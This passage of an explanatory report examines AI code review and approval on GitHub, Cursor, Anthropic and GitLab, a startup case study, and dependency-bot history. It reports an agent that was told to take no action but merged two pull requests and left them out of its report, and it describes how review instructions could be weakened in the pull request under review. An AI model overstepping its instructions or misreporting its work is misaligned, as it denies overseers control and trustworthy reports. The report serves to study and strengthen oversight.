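If Copilot's approval does count, it largely defeats the rule about the person who made the request. When an engineer asked Copilot for a change, GitHub would accept Copilot's approval but ignore the engineer's, even though the engineer is the only person who might have read the diff. GitHub introduced the 2022 setting to stop people from getting around a second reviewer in much this way, although Copilot does examine the code, unlike a simple approval script.

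The review may also partly repeat an earlier one. According to GitHub, the agent by default has Copilot code review check its changes before it finishes a pull request, and it tries to fix any problems found. A later approval from Copilot code review therefore adds less than one from a reviewer the agent hadn't already used.

A team that lets Copilot approve code can still ensure that a second person approves it by requiring two approvals. Copilot can give one, but the engineer who asked for the change can't give the other, so a colleague has to, as long as no other bot's approval counts. If a team already requires two approvals and turns on Copilot approvals without raising that number, a change may need approval from only one person and Copilot.

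GitHub also doesn't document whether a Copilot approval satisfies a code-owner rule, but the evidence suggests it doesn't. GitHub's announcement and guide refer only to the rule on the number of approvals. The code-owner rule requires approval from the owner named for the path, and GitHub doesn't describe Copilot as something a team can name as an owner. The rule on required reviewers is clearer, because it counts only approvals from members of the chosen team. A code-owner rule is therefore the safer way to require a person's approval, as long as the owning team has no machine accounts.

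Copilot's approval can also cover less of a change than a reader might think. Copilot doesn't review log files, SVG images or dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside components a program uses. A change to such a file can introduce malicious code. Since early November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) has grouped the files Copilot skipped under one heading in its overview. GitHub doesn't state whether Copilot withholds approval when it has skipped a file.

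The instructions that guide Copilot's reviews are another weak point. A repository can contain files with instructions on what Copilot should look for and which patterns it should accept. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) began reading these files from the branch under review instead of the main branch, so that people could test new instructions before merging them. That was reasonable while Copilot only commented, but now that its approval can count, an agent or engineer could weaken the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. GitHub hasn't said how much custom instructions can affect the approval, but a team that relies on it should require a human owner to approve any change to these files.

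GitHub's advice to add a human review sits awkwardly with a feature whose main practical effect is to let a team do without one.

### Cursor, Anthropic and GitLab

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offers *approval agents* that either approve a pull request or assign people to review it. According to a copy of its June 2026 documentation on Tech Dev Notes, these agents "do not replace a full code review". An agent can wait for Cursor's bug-finding and security reviewers to finish, and it won't approve the pull request if they report something that needs a human. It can also classify the change by risk and refuse to approve it if the risk exceeds the team's maximum.

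A team can put further rules, written in ordinary language, in files named APPROVAL_POLICY.md. The file closest to the changed code takes priority. If a pull request edits one of these files, Cursor uses the version on the base branch, or requires a human if it can't find one, so the pull request can't relax its own review. This is a better design than Copilot's handling of instructions.

In Cursor, policy files override the maximum risk level, so a lenient file in one folder can undo a strict setting in the dashboard. Only administrators can edit the approval agents there, but anyone who can get a policy file merged can affect what the agents approve. The obvious protection is to use the platform's own code-owner rule to require approval for changes to policy files. A model also has to interpret these files, whereas GitHub counts approvals and compares file paths mechanically. For example,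 an instruction to "approve small changes to login text" leaves the model to decide what is small.

Anthropic started with a more cautious system, which leaves comments but "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call", according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026). Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15–25, while GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds and costs no more than $5.

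Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that Code Review finds problems people had been missing or not bothering to mention. They don't show how many bugs it missed, which a team would need to know before letting it approve anything. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. A reviewer that can only comment can still prevent a failure like that if the person who approves reads the comment.

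Code Review still only comments, but Anthropic now sells a separate product that can approve code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, reports that Anthropic announced a bundle of Code Review and two other agents on November 23, 2026. PR Steward repairs failing checks and pushes commits in response to review comments. Claude Approvals decides who still has to approve and can give an approval itself. Cornelißen sees Anthropic as catching up with what GitHub had introduced in September.

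Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets, for each file path, how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. The conditions can include the size of the change, who opened it, or a model's judgment of how risky it is. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Like Cursor, Anthropic prevents a pull request from changing the rules that apply to it, in this case by reading the policy from the main branch. A team can start in *observe mode*, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it.

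The policy counts people in *seats*, and an author can fill one. One seat can therefore let authors merge work that nobody else has looked at, and guaranteeing a second person takes two. With no seats, a bot's pull request can merge before any human has seen it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because permission to approve doesn't start a Code Review, and the team has to connect the two. The policy doesn't block any merge unless the team makes it a required check on GitHub. Anthropic lists all of these cases in its documentation.

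GitLab, a rival platform, also has code-owner files and calls pull requests *merge requests*. According to GitLab's *Troubleshooting Code Owners*, the file must be in the target branch, the one that would receive the change. GitLab also checks that each user in the file has permission to approve merge requests, and that each group contains at least one user who does. Neither check establishes that the accounts belong to people. The page doesn't mention approvals by an AI reviewer or any equivalent of Copilot's approval setting.

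### One repository with two folders

Suppose the online shop from the receipts example keeps its login code in a folder called auth and its help pages in one called docs. Ruth and Omar own the login code. Kim is another engineer, and all three have write access. The shop wants to let Copilot approve changes to the help pages, but it wants an owner to approve any change to the login code and a colleague to approve everything else.

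An administrator would create a ruleset for the main branch that requires pull requests, one approval and code-owner approval, and that dismisses stale approvals. The code-owner file would name Ruth and Omar as owners of auth, the code-owner file itself, Copilot's instruction files and the workflow files. The administrator would turn on Copilot approvals only for docs, stop workflows from approving pull requests, specify which app's test results count, and leave the bypass list empty.

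| Pull request | Whose approval opens the gate | Setting that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kim fixes a help page | Copilot's or a colleague's | Copilot approvals for docs |
| Copilot writes a help page for Kim | Probably Copilot's; otherwise a colleague's, but not Kim's | Copilot approvals for docs; GitHub's rule on requesters |
| Kim changes the receipts code | Ruth's or Omar's | Path limit on Copilot's approvals |
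| Kim changes the login code | Ruth's or Omar's | Code-owner rule |
| Copilot changes the login code for Ruth | Omar's | Code-owner rule; GitHub's rule on requesters |
| Kim changes a help page and the login code together | Ruth's or Omar's | Code-owner rule |
| Kim edits Copilot's review instructions | Ruth's or Omar's | Code-owner rule |

The path limit on Copilot would probably protect the login code without the code-owner rule, but GitHub doesn't state what Copilot does with a pull request that mixes permitted and forbidden paths. The code-owner rule protects the login code even in that case, because it applies whenever a pull request touches an owned file. The receipts code has no owner in this setup, so only the path limit would protect it in a pull request that also changed a help page. The shop could test that case or give the receipts code an owner.

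The outcome for the change Copilot makes for Ruth is less certain than the table suggests. Omar's approval would satisfy both rules. GitHub says Ruth's approval doesn't count toward the number of approvals, but not whether it can still satisfy the code-owner rule. If it can, Kim could supply the one counted approval and Ruth could approve as the owner. A second person would then have agreed to the change, but perhaps not one who understands login. If Ruth's approval can't satisfy the code-owner rule, the shop would have to wait for Omar, the only other owner, to come back from vacation, so it might want to add a third.

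The docs folder may also be risky. Many help sites need a program to build them, and that program's package.json could easily be in docs. Copilot is allowed to approve changes in that folder but doesn't review package.json, so the shop should name an owner for that file. The shop should also keep requiring a person to click before workflows run on Copilot's changes, because building a help site can run code that nobody has read.

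### What settings can't establish

GitHub's repository settings can guarantee that an account with the right permissions approved a specific version of the code. No setting makes the reviewer read it, so a reviewer can approve a change to the login code from a phone without scrolling past the description. A team could require that every comment be resolved before merging, but someone can resolve a comment without acting on it, and a pull request with no comments meets the requirement automatically.

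Copilot leaves more evidence of its reviews than Omar does. GitHub shows how much effort a review used, which files Copilot skipped and, in some cases, which instructions it drew on. This is enough to catch a reviewer that never opened a file, but not to establish that the review was good. The announcement of Copilot approvals sets no minimum level of effort, and GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a mode in November in which Copilot chooses how deeply to look, up to a maximum that administrators set. If Copilot mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one, it may review it quickly and approve it. GitHub now also shows how teams respond to Copilot's comments in each repository, but this doesn't reveal the bugs Copilot failed to mention.

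Settings also cannot establish that two accounts represent two independent judgments. GitHub's rule for Copilot is a serious attempt at this, but if Ruth wanted a change, she could satisfy the rule by asking Kim to request it and then approving it herself. Teams without agents have this problem too, but agents make it worse because writing a request takes so little time.

Paths are also a rough guide to risk. A configuration file outside auth might control how long a login lasts, and changing one number in it could matter more than rewriting a login screen. The code-owner rule wouldn't cover that file unless someone had added it. Such gaps are more likely to matter when agents edit many files at once, and better enforcement won't fix them because the files are missing from the team's list.

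Settings also change, so a ruleset's empty bypass list in December doesn't show that the list was empty in June, or that administrators never briefly switched off a rule to release an urgent fix. To find out what happened to the changes that merged, an auditor needs the approval records, the history of the settings, and a way to identify who owned each account.

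## A case study of approval records at a fintech startup

Bashi AI, a London startup, couldn't establish who had decided to accept many of its changes, even though it had approval records for its code and a partial history of its settings, and knew who owned each account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the problem. Manji, the company's technical lead, found no earlier study of how well such records work as audit evidence inside a team that depends on them.

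Bashi builds software that credit funds use to analyze borrowers. Prospective clients asked how it protected their confidential documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. As evidence for the criterion on changes, it chose to use approval by someone other than the author. Under its rule, a change could enter the main branch or go live only with that approval and a passing test.

The three-person engineering team consists of Manji, who is the technical lead, and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some wrote features, one merged finished work, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. These sessions had no bot identities and all used Manji's own GitHub account, while the engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts. An engineer's agent could therefore write a change and Manji's agent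 could approve it, and GitHub would show an engineer's change with the technical lead's approval.

### How the study tested each merge

The study covers all 786 pull requests that merged between July 21, when the company created the repository, and October 16, 2026. Agents had a part in about 657 of them, counting those with an explicit agent marker and those that came from the lead's account without one. (For the second group, Manji could check 342 and traced 330 to an agent session.)

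Manji compared GitHub's records with about 2,240 saved files from agent sessions. When a session had issued a command to approve or merge, he matched the command to the next event GitHub recorded. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The saved sessions go back only to September 14, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and they come only from Manji's machine. He also asked each of the two engineers five questions.

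For each merge, the study then recomputed what it calls the *core gate property*. A merge has this property if, before the merge, someone other than the author approved the exact revision that merged and the required test passed on that revision. An approval doesn't count if the reviewer later replaced it or GitHub dismissed it, and a test doesn't count if it started after the merge. GitHub should enforce these conditions on protected branches, but recomputing the property from the records also catches merges that GitHub's rules never covered.

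One typical pull request that passed came from an engineer's account. It changed 922 lines, and its commits had agent markers. The test passed. A script then updated the branch from main, which created a new revision, so the earlier result no longer applied. Another engineer's account approved the new revision, the test passed on it, and the lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later.

Pull request 1344 met neither condition. Agents had built a redesign of the product's front end as a *stack* of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. On October 14 an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then began merging the stack from the top down. At 17:16:47 it merged the top pull request into the branch of number 1344, which gave 1344 a new revision that nobody had approved and no test had run on. Nine seconds later it merged 1344. The test on that revision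 passed, but it began at 17:27:29, more than ten minutes after the merge.

Five more pull requests in the stack failed in the same way. None of these merges broke Bashi's rule, which didn't cover working branches, and the combined change got a fresh approval and a passing test before it reached main. But that approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the record can't show whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

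### The 71 approvals

Through September 27, only 103 of 391 merges had the property, excluding merges by a bot that updates outside components. The test had passed before 379 of the 391, so the usual problem was a missing approval. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 merges had the property. Some earlier merges went through while enforcement was off. From October 3, all 263 non-bot merges into main had the property, and an auditor who tested only the gate would have found no exceptions.

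Manji then checked who had approved each of the 263 merges. An engineer had approved 192 of them, mostly work that the lead's agents had submitted. The other 71, or 27%, had approval only from the lead's account, and the saved sessions show that an agent submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers from the engineer's side. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had gone live.

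The number of changes that no second person accepted could be well below 71. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on. At other times he left the decision to an agent that he had told to review the change critically. GitHub's record shows which account acted, and the saved sessions show which agent used it, but neither shows who decided. Manji kept no record of his own, so nobody can now work out the actual number.

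An auditor also can't assume that the agents did only what Manji wanted. In August, he told one to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. He found out from a routine query because the agent's report didn't mention the merges. By October, he had written 45 standing corrections for the agents, 35 of which were instructions with no mechanism to enforce them.

The other 192 approvals don't prove that a human reviewed the code either, because Manji had no saved sessions from the engineers' machines and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

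Manji took the distinction between acting and deciding from Chung and Hassan's *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026). They classified 29,585 pull requests from public projects by who started the work and who merged it, and found 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review first, so the bot had probably only carried out a human decision, the reverse of Manji's case. For the other 21, the logs didn't show whether the merge came from a rule that people had set up or from an agent's decision.

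At Bashi, the agents used a person's account, which is harder to detect. Chung and Hassan sorted accounts into humans and agents by account type and name, so they couldn't have found an agent that used a person's login, and they would have counted every merge from the lead's account as human. Even so, their main finding, that people held nearly all the authority to merge, may well have been true in mid-2025, the period most of their data covers.

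GitHub's audit log probably wouldn't have settled the matter at Bashi, whose plan didn't include API access to it. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with GitHub's controls and the vendors' terms. They found that the audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or what the reviewer assessed. Pull requests do keep approvals, which is how Manji could count them. The log also has a field for whether an AI agent acted, but it's hard to see how GitHub could fill it in correctly when an agent uses a person's login.

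Vendors differ in how they attribute an agent's work. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's Copilot agent is listed as the author of its commits, and the person who assigned the work is listed as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies in review discussions under the person's account, and only a label in the text distinguishes them from the person's own. A team that uses both agents could end up with opposite conventions in the same repository.

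The AI approvals that GitHub introduced in September are easier to interpret because they come from the AI reviewer's own account. Bashi's arrangement also let an AI system supply the approval that counted, but the pull request showed the technical lead's name. As a safeguard, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of Copilot's work, but this rule didn't apply to Bashi's agents because they weren't using Copilot's identity.

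### What the engineers read

Manji asked the engineers to rate, out of five, whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered four. The second answered three and wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." The second engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post the review. Manji is their manager, so if anything they had reason to overstate how much they read.

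They agreed more closely on when review was useful. Both said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. The engineer who uses review agents found a test that failed in three of five local runs, although the automated run had passed, and the fix went in before the merge. The other saw little value when they had "read the diff on its own, like a model would". Two people's answers can't establish how reviewers behave in general, but they suggest that asking whether someone read every line may miss much of the value of human review.

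The same engineer who found the unreliable test also approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", just after the period the study covers. The precondition was a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix separately for one of them. The engineer had made a conditional decision and written it down, but the gate counted only the approval. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes instead.

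Tying approvals to exact revisions also has a drawback. From September 28 onward, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed since the reviewer approved it. In 29 cases the change was only an update from the main branch. One engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update left the diff unchanged. Requests like that may train reviewers to approve the next one without checking it, and it could contain a real change.

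### What a team should record

Manji proposes eight measures, of which only one was in place during the study.

| Measure | Status at Bashi |
|---|---|
| Give each kind of agent its own identity, require approval from a code owner who is a person, and let only people change protection settings | Planned; untested |
| Require someone other than the last account to push to approve the latest revision | Planned; untested |
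| Put the agent session's identifier in every review and merge message | Planned; untested |
| Decide which branches the gate covers, and extend the rules to any others whose merges need evidence | Planned; untested |
| Make merging tools check the required test itself on the latest revision, not a summary status | In place |
| Recompute the gate property on a schedule, with separate results for each branch | Done once, for the study |
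| Log who or what changed the protection settings and why, and keep a history of what the required test contains | Untested |
| Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they rely on | Untested as a routine |

Bashi adopted the measure on merging tools after a script relied on a summary status and recorded four merges as passed. The required test had failed in three of them and hadn't started in the fourth.

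Separate identities would show when an agent had acted, but they wouldn't stop its approval from counting. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji's first measure therefore adds the code-owner rule, so that agents could still comment and even approve, but their approval wouldn't satisfy the review requirement.

Recording who decided is harder. If an agent adds "approved on the lead's instruction" to every review, that is only the agent's own statement. Manji argues that a record of the decision is credible only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. The simplest such record is the person's own approval, from a login that no agent holds. He also wants teams to define what that approval means. At Bashi, according to one engineer, it meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that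 anyone had read every line.

This would have been feasible. The 71 merges took place over two weeks, so Manji would have had to approve about five a day himself, plus any repeat approvals after updates. On days when the engineers approved anything, their median was 6.5 approvals. The time he would have needed depends on how carefully he reviewed each merge.

As of October 19, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to take the first four measures before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the description of the company's controls.

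The study supports some claims better than others. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and used Claude to help analyze the data and draft the paper. Outsiders can't check the 71 against the saved sessions because the company won't release them. Still, he had little to gain from a finding that complicates his own company's audit, and one such team is enough to show that a clean approval record can hide who made the decision. But the 27% figure comes from one repository over two weeks, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

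No auditor has assessed the evidence. Manji expects that an auditor would assume the technical lead personally gave the 43 approvals for changes that went live, unless the company explained otherwise. An auditor who accepted his explanation might still object that the lead's account could approve a change, merge it and alter the rules that protected the branch. This combination of permissions would be a weakness even if Manji had read every line himself.

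## The record of dependency update bots

Bot updates to outside components have a longer record than any other kind of machine-written change. Many teams make an exception for these updates, and some have merged them for years with little or no reading. Manji's main counts at Bashi left out merges by a bot of this kind.

### How a bot proposes an update

Most programs rely on *dependencies*, which are packages of code that other people write and publish. The online shop from the receipts example might use one to format prices. That package may depend on others, which become the shop's *indirect* dependencies. Programmers get packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java.

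Under a convention called *semantic versioning*, the number of a release indicates how much has changed. If the shop uses version 2.3.4 of the price package, 2.3.5 is a *patch* that should only fix bugs, 2.4.0 is a *minor* version that adds features, and 3.0.0 is a *major* version that may break code written for the old one. If the shop accepts a range of versions, a fresh installation may fetch a new release without anyone deciding to update. The shop can prevent this with a *lock file*, which lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency.

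A dependency update bot checks package registries and opens a pull request when a new version appears. Greenkeeper, an early bot for npm, shut down in 2020. Renovate and Dependabot both date from 2017, and GitHub owns Dependabot. A typical update changes a version number and some lines of the lock file. The diff doesn't contain the package's new code, so a reviewer who reads the whole diff still hasn't read the code the team will run.

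The usual auto-merge rule accepts a patch or minor version if the required checks pass. Some teams also require the release to be a few days old or to have a good score from other projects that have tried it.

### What teams did with the pull requests

Mirhosseini and Parnin, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, compared 7,470 JavaScript projects in 2017. Projects that used the update bot Greenkeeper upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without a tool, though teams that install such a bot may be keener to update anyway. The Greenkeeper projects merged only 32% of the bot's pull requests. Developers had some reason for caution, because 24% of the builds failed, and several projects reverted to the old version two or three days after merging an update.

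Five years later, *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found a much higher merge rate for Dependabot. The 1,823 active projects studied merged 70% of Dependabot's 502,752 routine pull requests, with a median merge time of about four hours. The two merge rates aren't directly comparable, because this study included only projects that had already merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which excludes teams that tried the bot and ignored it.

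An unmerged update may have been superseded rather than rejected. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a newer version had superseded 69.6% of the bot pull requests that projects refused. Studies that look only at bots' pull requests also mostly capture the quick adoptions. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed security fixes through Maven projects and found that projects adopted bot-proposed updates after 9 days, compared with 89 days for developer-proposed ones. More than 40% of adoptions had no linked pull request or issue.

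It is harder to say how many of these updates someone read before merging. Automatic merging tools accounted for 8.17% of the pull requests in He and colleagues' study. But in their survey of 131 developers, about 85% agreed that they quickly merge an update if the tests pass and otherwise make the update by hand. One wrote that auto-merge "basically already happens when I merge such PRs".

GitHub had refused to build auto-merge into Dependabot, arguing that malicious packages could then spread without maintainers' supervision. That is a good argument if maintainers check the updates, but if they approve whenever the tests pass, requiring them to merge manually mostly just delays the update.

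The number of pull requests helps explain the clicking. Neighbourhoodie (2025) recalls that some of Greenkeeper's first users found the number off-putting. Even after a redesign, the bot created a lot of work. In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) examined 93,196 of its reports of failed updates, which made up about half of all the issues in the projects studied. About a fifth of users' comments on these reports called them false alarms. When Greenkeeper automatically restored the old version, the build still failed more than two-thirds of the time, so something other than the update was often at fault.

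Dependabot's users showed the same fatigue. When projects changed the limit on open pull requests three months or more after adopting Dependabot, they lowered it 62.5% of the time. About 11% of the projects dropped Dependabot, and notification fatigue was the most common of the few reasons they recorded. Of the projects that dropped it, 68% kept automating updates by moving to another bot or writing their own scripts.

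In 613 npm projects, the average dependency was 49 days behind the latest release when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. The lag had fallen by about as much in the three months before adoption, so Dependabot probably caused only part of the later improvement, although He and colleagues did find a distinct drop at the time of adoption.

### What a version number and a passing test establish

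Estimates of how often updates break projects vary with the definition of a break. *Breaking-Good* (2024) cites a study of 18,415 Maven packages in which 11.58% of updates introduced breaking changes that affected the project using them. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a similar 11.7% for npm, but also a Maven study in which only 2.30% of upgrades made a project's tests fail. The samples differ, so the gap between 2.30% and the higher figures doesn't measure how many breaks the tests missed.

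The "patch or minor" condition gives less protection than its name suggests. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, cites a Maven study in which 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patches contained at least one breaking change. Most of these changes do no harm to a particular project, which may never call the part that changed, but the labels still aren't reliable enough to replace a test. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) used 157 updates that had stopped Java projects from compiling, of which 91 were major versions, 63 were minor and 3 were patches. An auto-merge rule limited to patches would have excluded all but 3 of them, while the usual rule, which also allows minor updates, would have left 66 for the build to catch.

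A build catches code that won't compile, but it is much less likely to catch a change in how an updated pricing package rounds refunds, unless somebody wrote a test for refunds. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) measured how many calls to dependencies were exercised by tests in 521 Java projects, chosen for signs of good testing. In the median project, the tests exercised 58% of direct calls to dependencies. The figure fell to about 20% when they included calls that reached indirect dependencies.

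They then planted simple faults in the dependencies of 262 projects, for example by replacing one arithmetic operation with another. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. A passing test is therefore weak evidence about the parts of a package that the project's tests barely touch. These figures don't mean that half of all bad updates get through, because most real releases aren't faulty and their publishers have usually tested them.

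Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot pull requests by hand and judged four unsafe. The projects' tests passed on three of the four, and at least two of those three were minor updates, which the usual auto-merge rule would have merged. The sample is tiny, and the maintainers confirmed only one of the four judgments. An analysis tool flagged all four by tracing which changed functions a project could reach, but it also flagged some safe updates.

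Dependabot offers a *compatibility score* to help projects with weak tests. The score is the share of projects whose tests passed after the same update, and Dependabot displays it once it has five results. A study by He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4% of pull requests. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) examined 579,206 pull requests and found that the scores often rested on very few projects. In that paper's invented example, a developer trusts a 100% score based on five projects, including her own, and the update breaks her application. Her test results had counted toward the score even though her tests never covered the part that changed.

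### Malicious releases and waiting periods

Version numbers and tests are meant to catch honest mistakes. In September 2025, an attacker stole an npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours, long enough for an update bot to propose them.

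On March 31, 2026, attackers did the same to axios, a widely used package for web requests. Datadog Security Labs found that the source code of the malicious version, 1.14.1, was identical to that of 1.14.0. The attackers had only added a dependency that axios never used and that contained a backdoor. The version number marked the release as a patch, and a project's tests would probably have passed because axios itself behaved as before. A careful reader of the lock file might have noticed the unfamiliar package name, but a reviewer who saw only a patch release and passing tests would have had no reason to look further.

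A merge gate can also come too late, because the platform has to install a package before testing it, and some malicious packages run code on installation. That code can steal any passwords the test workflow can access, even if the team never merges the update. GitHub therefore advises teams to disable installation scripts where they can and to limit what their build systems may access.

OpenAI was among those affected, as the workflow that signs its macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. In *Axios developer tool compromise*, OpenAI blames a reference that could move to new code without warning and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. OpenAI then sped up its rollout of minimum-age controls, but a second attack still led it to replace its signing certificate, according to its report *Our response to the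 TanStack npm supply chain attack*.

OpenAI's explanation of the axios incident doesn't mention an update bot. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that installing new releases immediately is dangerous, but not how many malicious versions arrived through auto-merged pull requests. Even the size of an attack can be uncertain. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported that the August 2026 worm had hit over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported over 1,300 on the same day.

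The main response has been to wait before adopting new releases. Renovate has offered such a delay since 2019, originally because npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which can break the builds of anyone who adopted it at once. Willison lists similar settings that seven package managers introduced or extended between September 2025 and February 2026. A setting in the package manager also covers installations that no bot proposed.

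Few teams used Dependabot's update delay while it was optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) checked 1,462 popular repositories ten months after the delay became generally available. Only 135 had used it, most often with a wait of seven days. More than half of the adoptions motivated only by security followed a warning from an automated security checker.

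Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Updates that fix known vulnerabilities are exempt, because waiting would leave a project exposed to a flaw that attackers can already read about. Few projects chose to wait when it was optional, which suggests that the default will protect far more of them and that vendors' defaults for AI approval matter for the same reason.

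GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known incidents to support the delay, which it says could have blocked most of the malicious releases that registries removed quickly. The delay does little against an attacker who is willing to wait. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a group that had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. A delay also depends on somebody else examining the release in the meantime. Security companies and automated scanners do this, so projects that wait aren't all relying on one another to find problems.

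### One approver for thousands of changes at Google

Google has a different way to avoid reading every mechanical change. Most of its code is in one repository, and the owners of each part normally approve changes to it. *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020) describes how the company makes large changes, such as replacing an old function that thousands of projects call. A committee first considers the engineer's plan, and then a tool splits the work into small changes, tests each one and sends it for review.

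A *global approver*, who has ownership rights across the whole codebase and knows the language or library involved, can approve all the changes, so the engineer doesn't have to get approval from thousands of owners. The approver works out with the engineer what a correct change should look like, then uses pattern-matching tools to approve the changes that match and reads the exceptions. Meta has a similar blanket acceptance for deterministic code transformations.

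At Google, a named person still approves the transformation, rather than each diff. This is safer than having someone approve a thousand pull requests one by one, because their attention would fail long before the end. It works because a fixed program makes the edits, so an approver who understands the transformation can mostly predict the results.

A coding agent that makes the same thousand edits one by one might make 998 as expected and the other two differently. A team could instead ask the agent to write a program that makes the edits, have a person review that program, and then run it everywhere. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* explores a version of this idea, in which agents write rules for repairing code that an update has broken.

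### How far the comparison with coding agents holds

People who favor AI approval can fairly point out that teams already accept a lot of code without reading it. A one-line version bump may bring in thousands of lines written by strangers, while an agent's twelve-line fix is visible in full. It seems odd for the shop to auto-merge updates to the price package but require a person to review a corrected label.

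Unlike the shop's own code, the price package has people outside the shop who could catch a problem. Its publishers wrote and tested the release, other projects install it, and security researchers may examine it. None of this guarantees that anyone read the new code, so *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) proposes measuring how much of an update its publishers reviewed. But an agent's change to the receipts code exists only at the shop, so nobody else will read it if the shop doesn't.

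Existing tests are also often less useful for checking an agent's change than for checking a version bump. A version bump is usually supposed to leave the shop's behavior unchanged, and the existing tests check for that. An agent's change is often supposed to alter the behavior, so the old tests can show that it hasn't broken something else, but not that the new behavior is right. The agent may write the new test itself, and if it misunderstood the request, both the code and the test may be wrong.

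| Safeguard for updates | Does it carry over to a coding agent's changes? |
|---|---|
| Accept only patch or minor versions | No. Limits on size and file paths are a rough substitute. |
| Require existing tests to pass | Partly. The agent must not be able to weaken the tests, and somebody has to check the intended new behavior. |
| Use results from other projects | No. No other project has the same change. |
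| Wait a few days before merging | Hardly. Nobody else is examining the change, so releasing it to a few customers first is more useful. |
| Limit the number of open pull requests | Yes. Reviewers tire of agents' pull requests too. |
| Restrict what code can access during tests | Yes. Unread code can do harm before it merges. |
| Approve one transformation for many changes | Only if a fixed program makes the edits. |
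| Return to the previous version | Often, but later work may already depend on the agent's change. |

Some pull requests fall between the two categories because an update may need changes to the shop's own code, which an agent can now make. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests agents on such cases, drawn from bot pull requests to which people had added substantial code before merging. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) argues against calling an agent for every update, partly because the agent's work takes up reviewers' attention. Once an agent has edited the source code, the pull request is no longer a simple version bump, even if Dependabot opened it. An auto-merge rule should therefore check which files changed as well as which account opened the pull request.

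Agents also choose dependencies themselves, and they have done somewhat worse than people. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), 2.5% of the versions that agents selected had known vulnerabilities, against 1.6% for humans. A safer release was usually available at the time. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, since 36.8% needed a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of the humans'. A team that auto-merges Dependabot's patches would therefore be unwise to do the same for agents' pull requests that edit package.json. Requiring Copilot's approval wouldn't help, because Copilot doesn't review that file.

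## Risk scoring and automatic approval at Meta

Dependabot's updates are similar enough that a team can write one merge rule for most of them. A coding agent's changes can range from fixing a typo on a help page to rewriting the login code, so a team that wants to skip human review for some of them has to sort them first. In *risk-tiered review*, a team sorts changes into classes, called *risk tiers*, and sets a level of review for each. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that does this for hundreds of thousands of changes and can merge some of them without human review.

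### Three ways to sort changes

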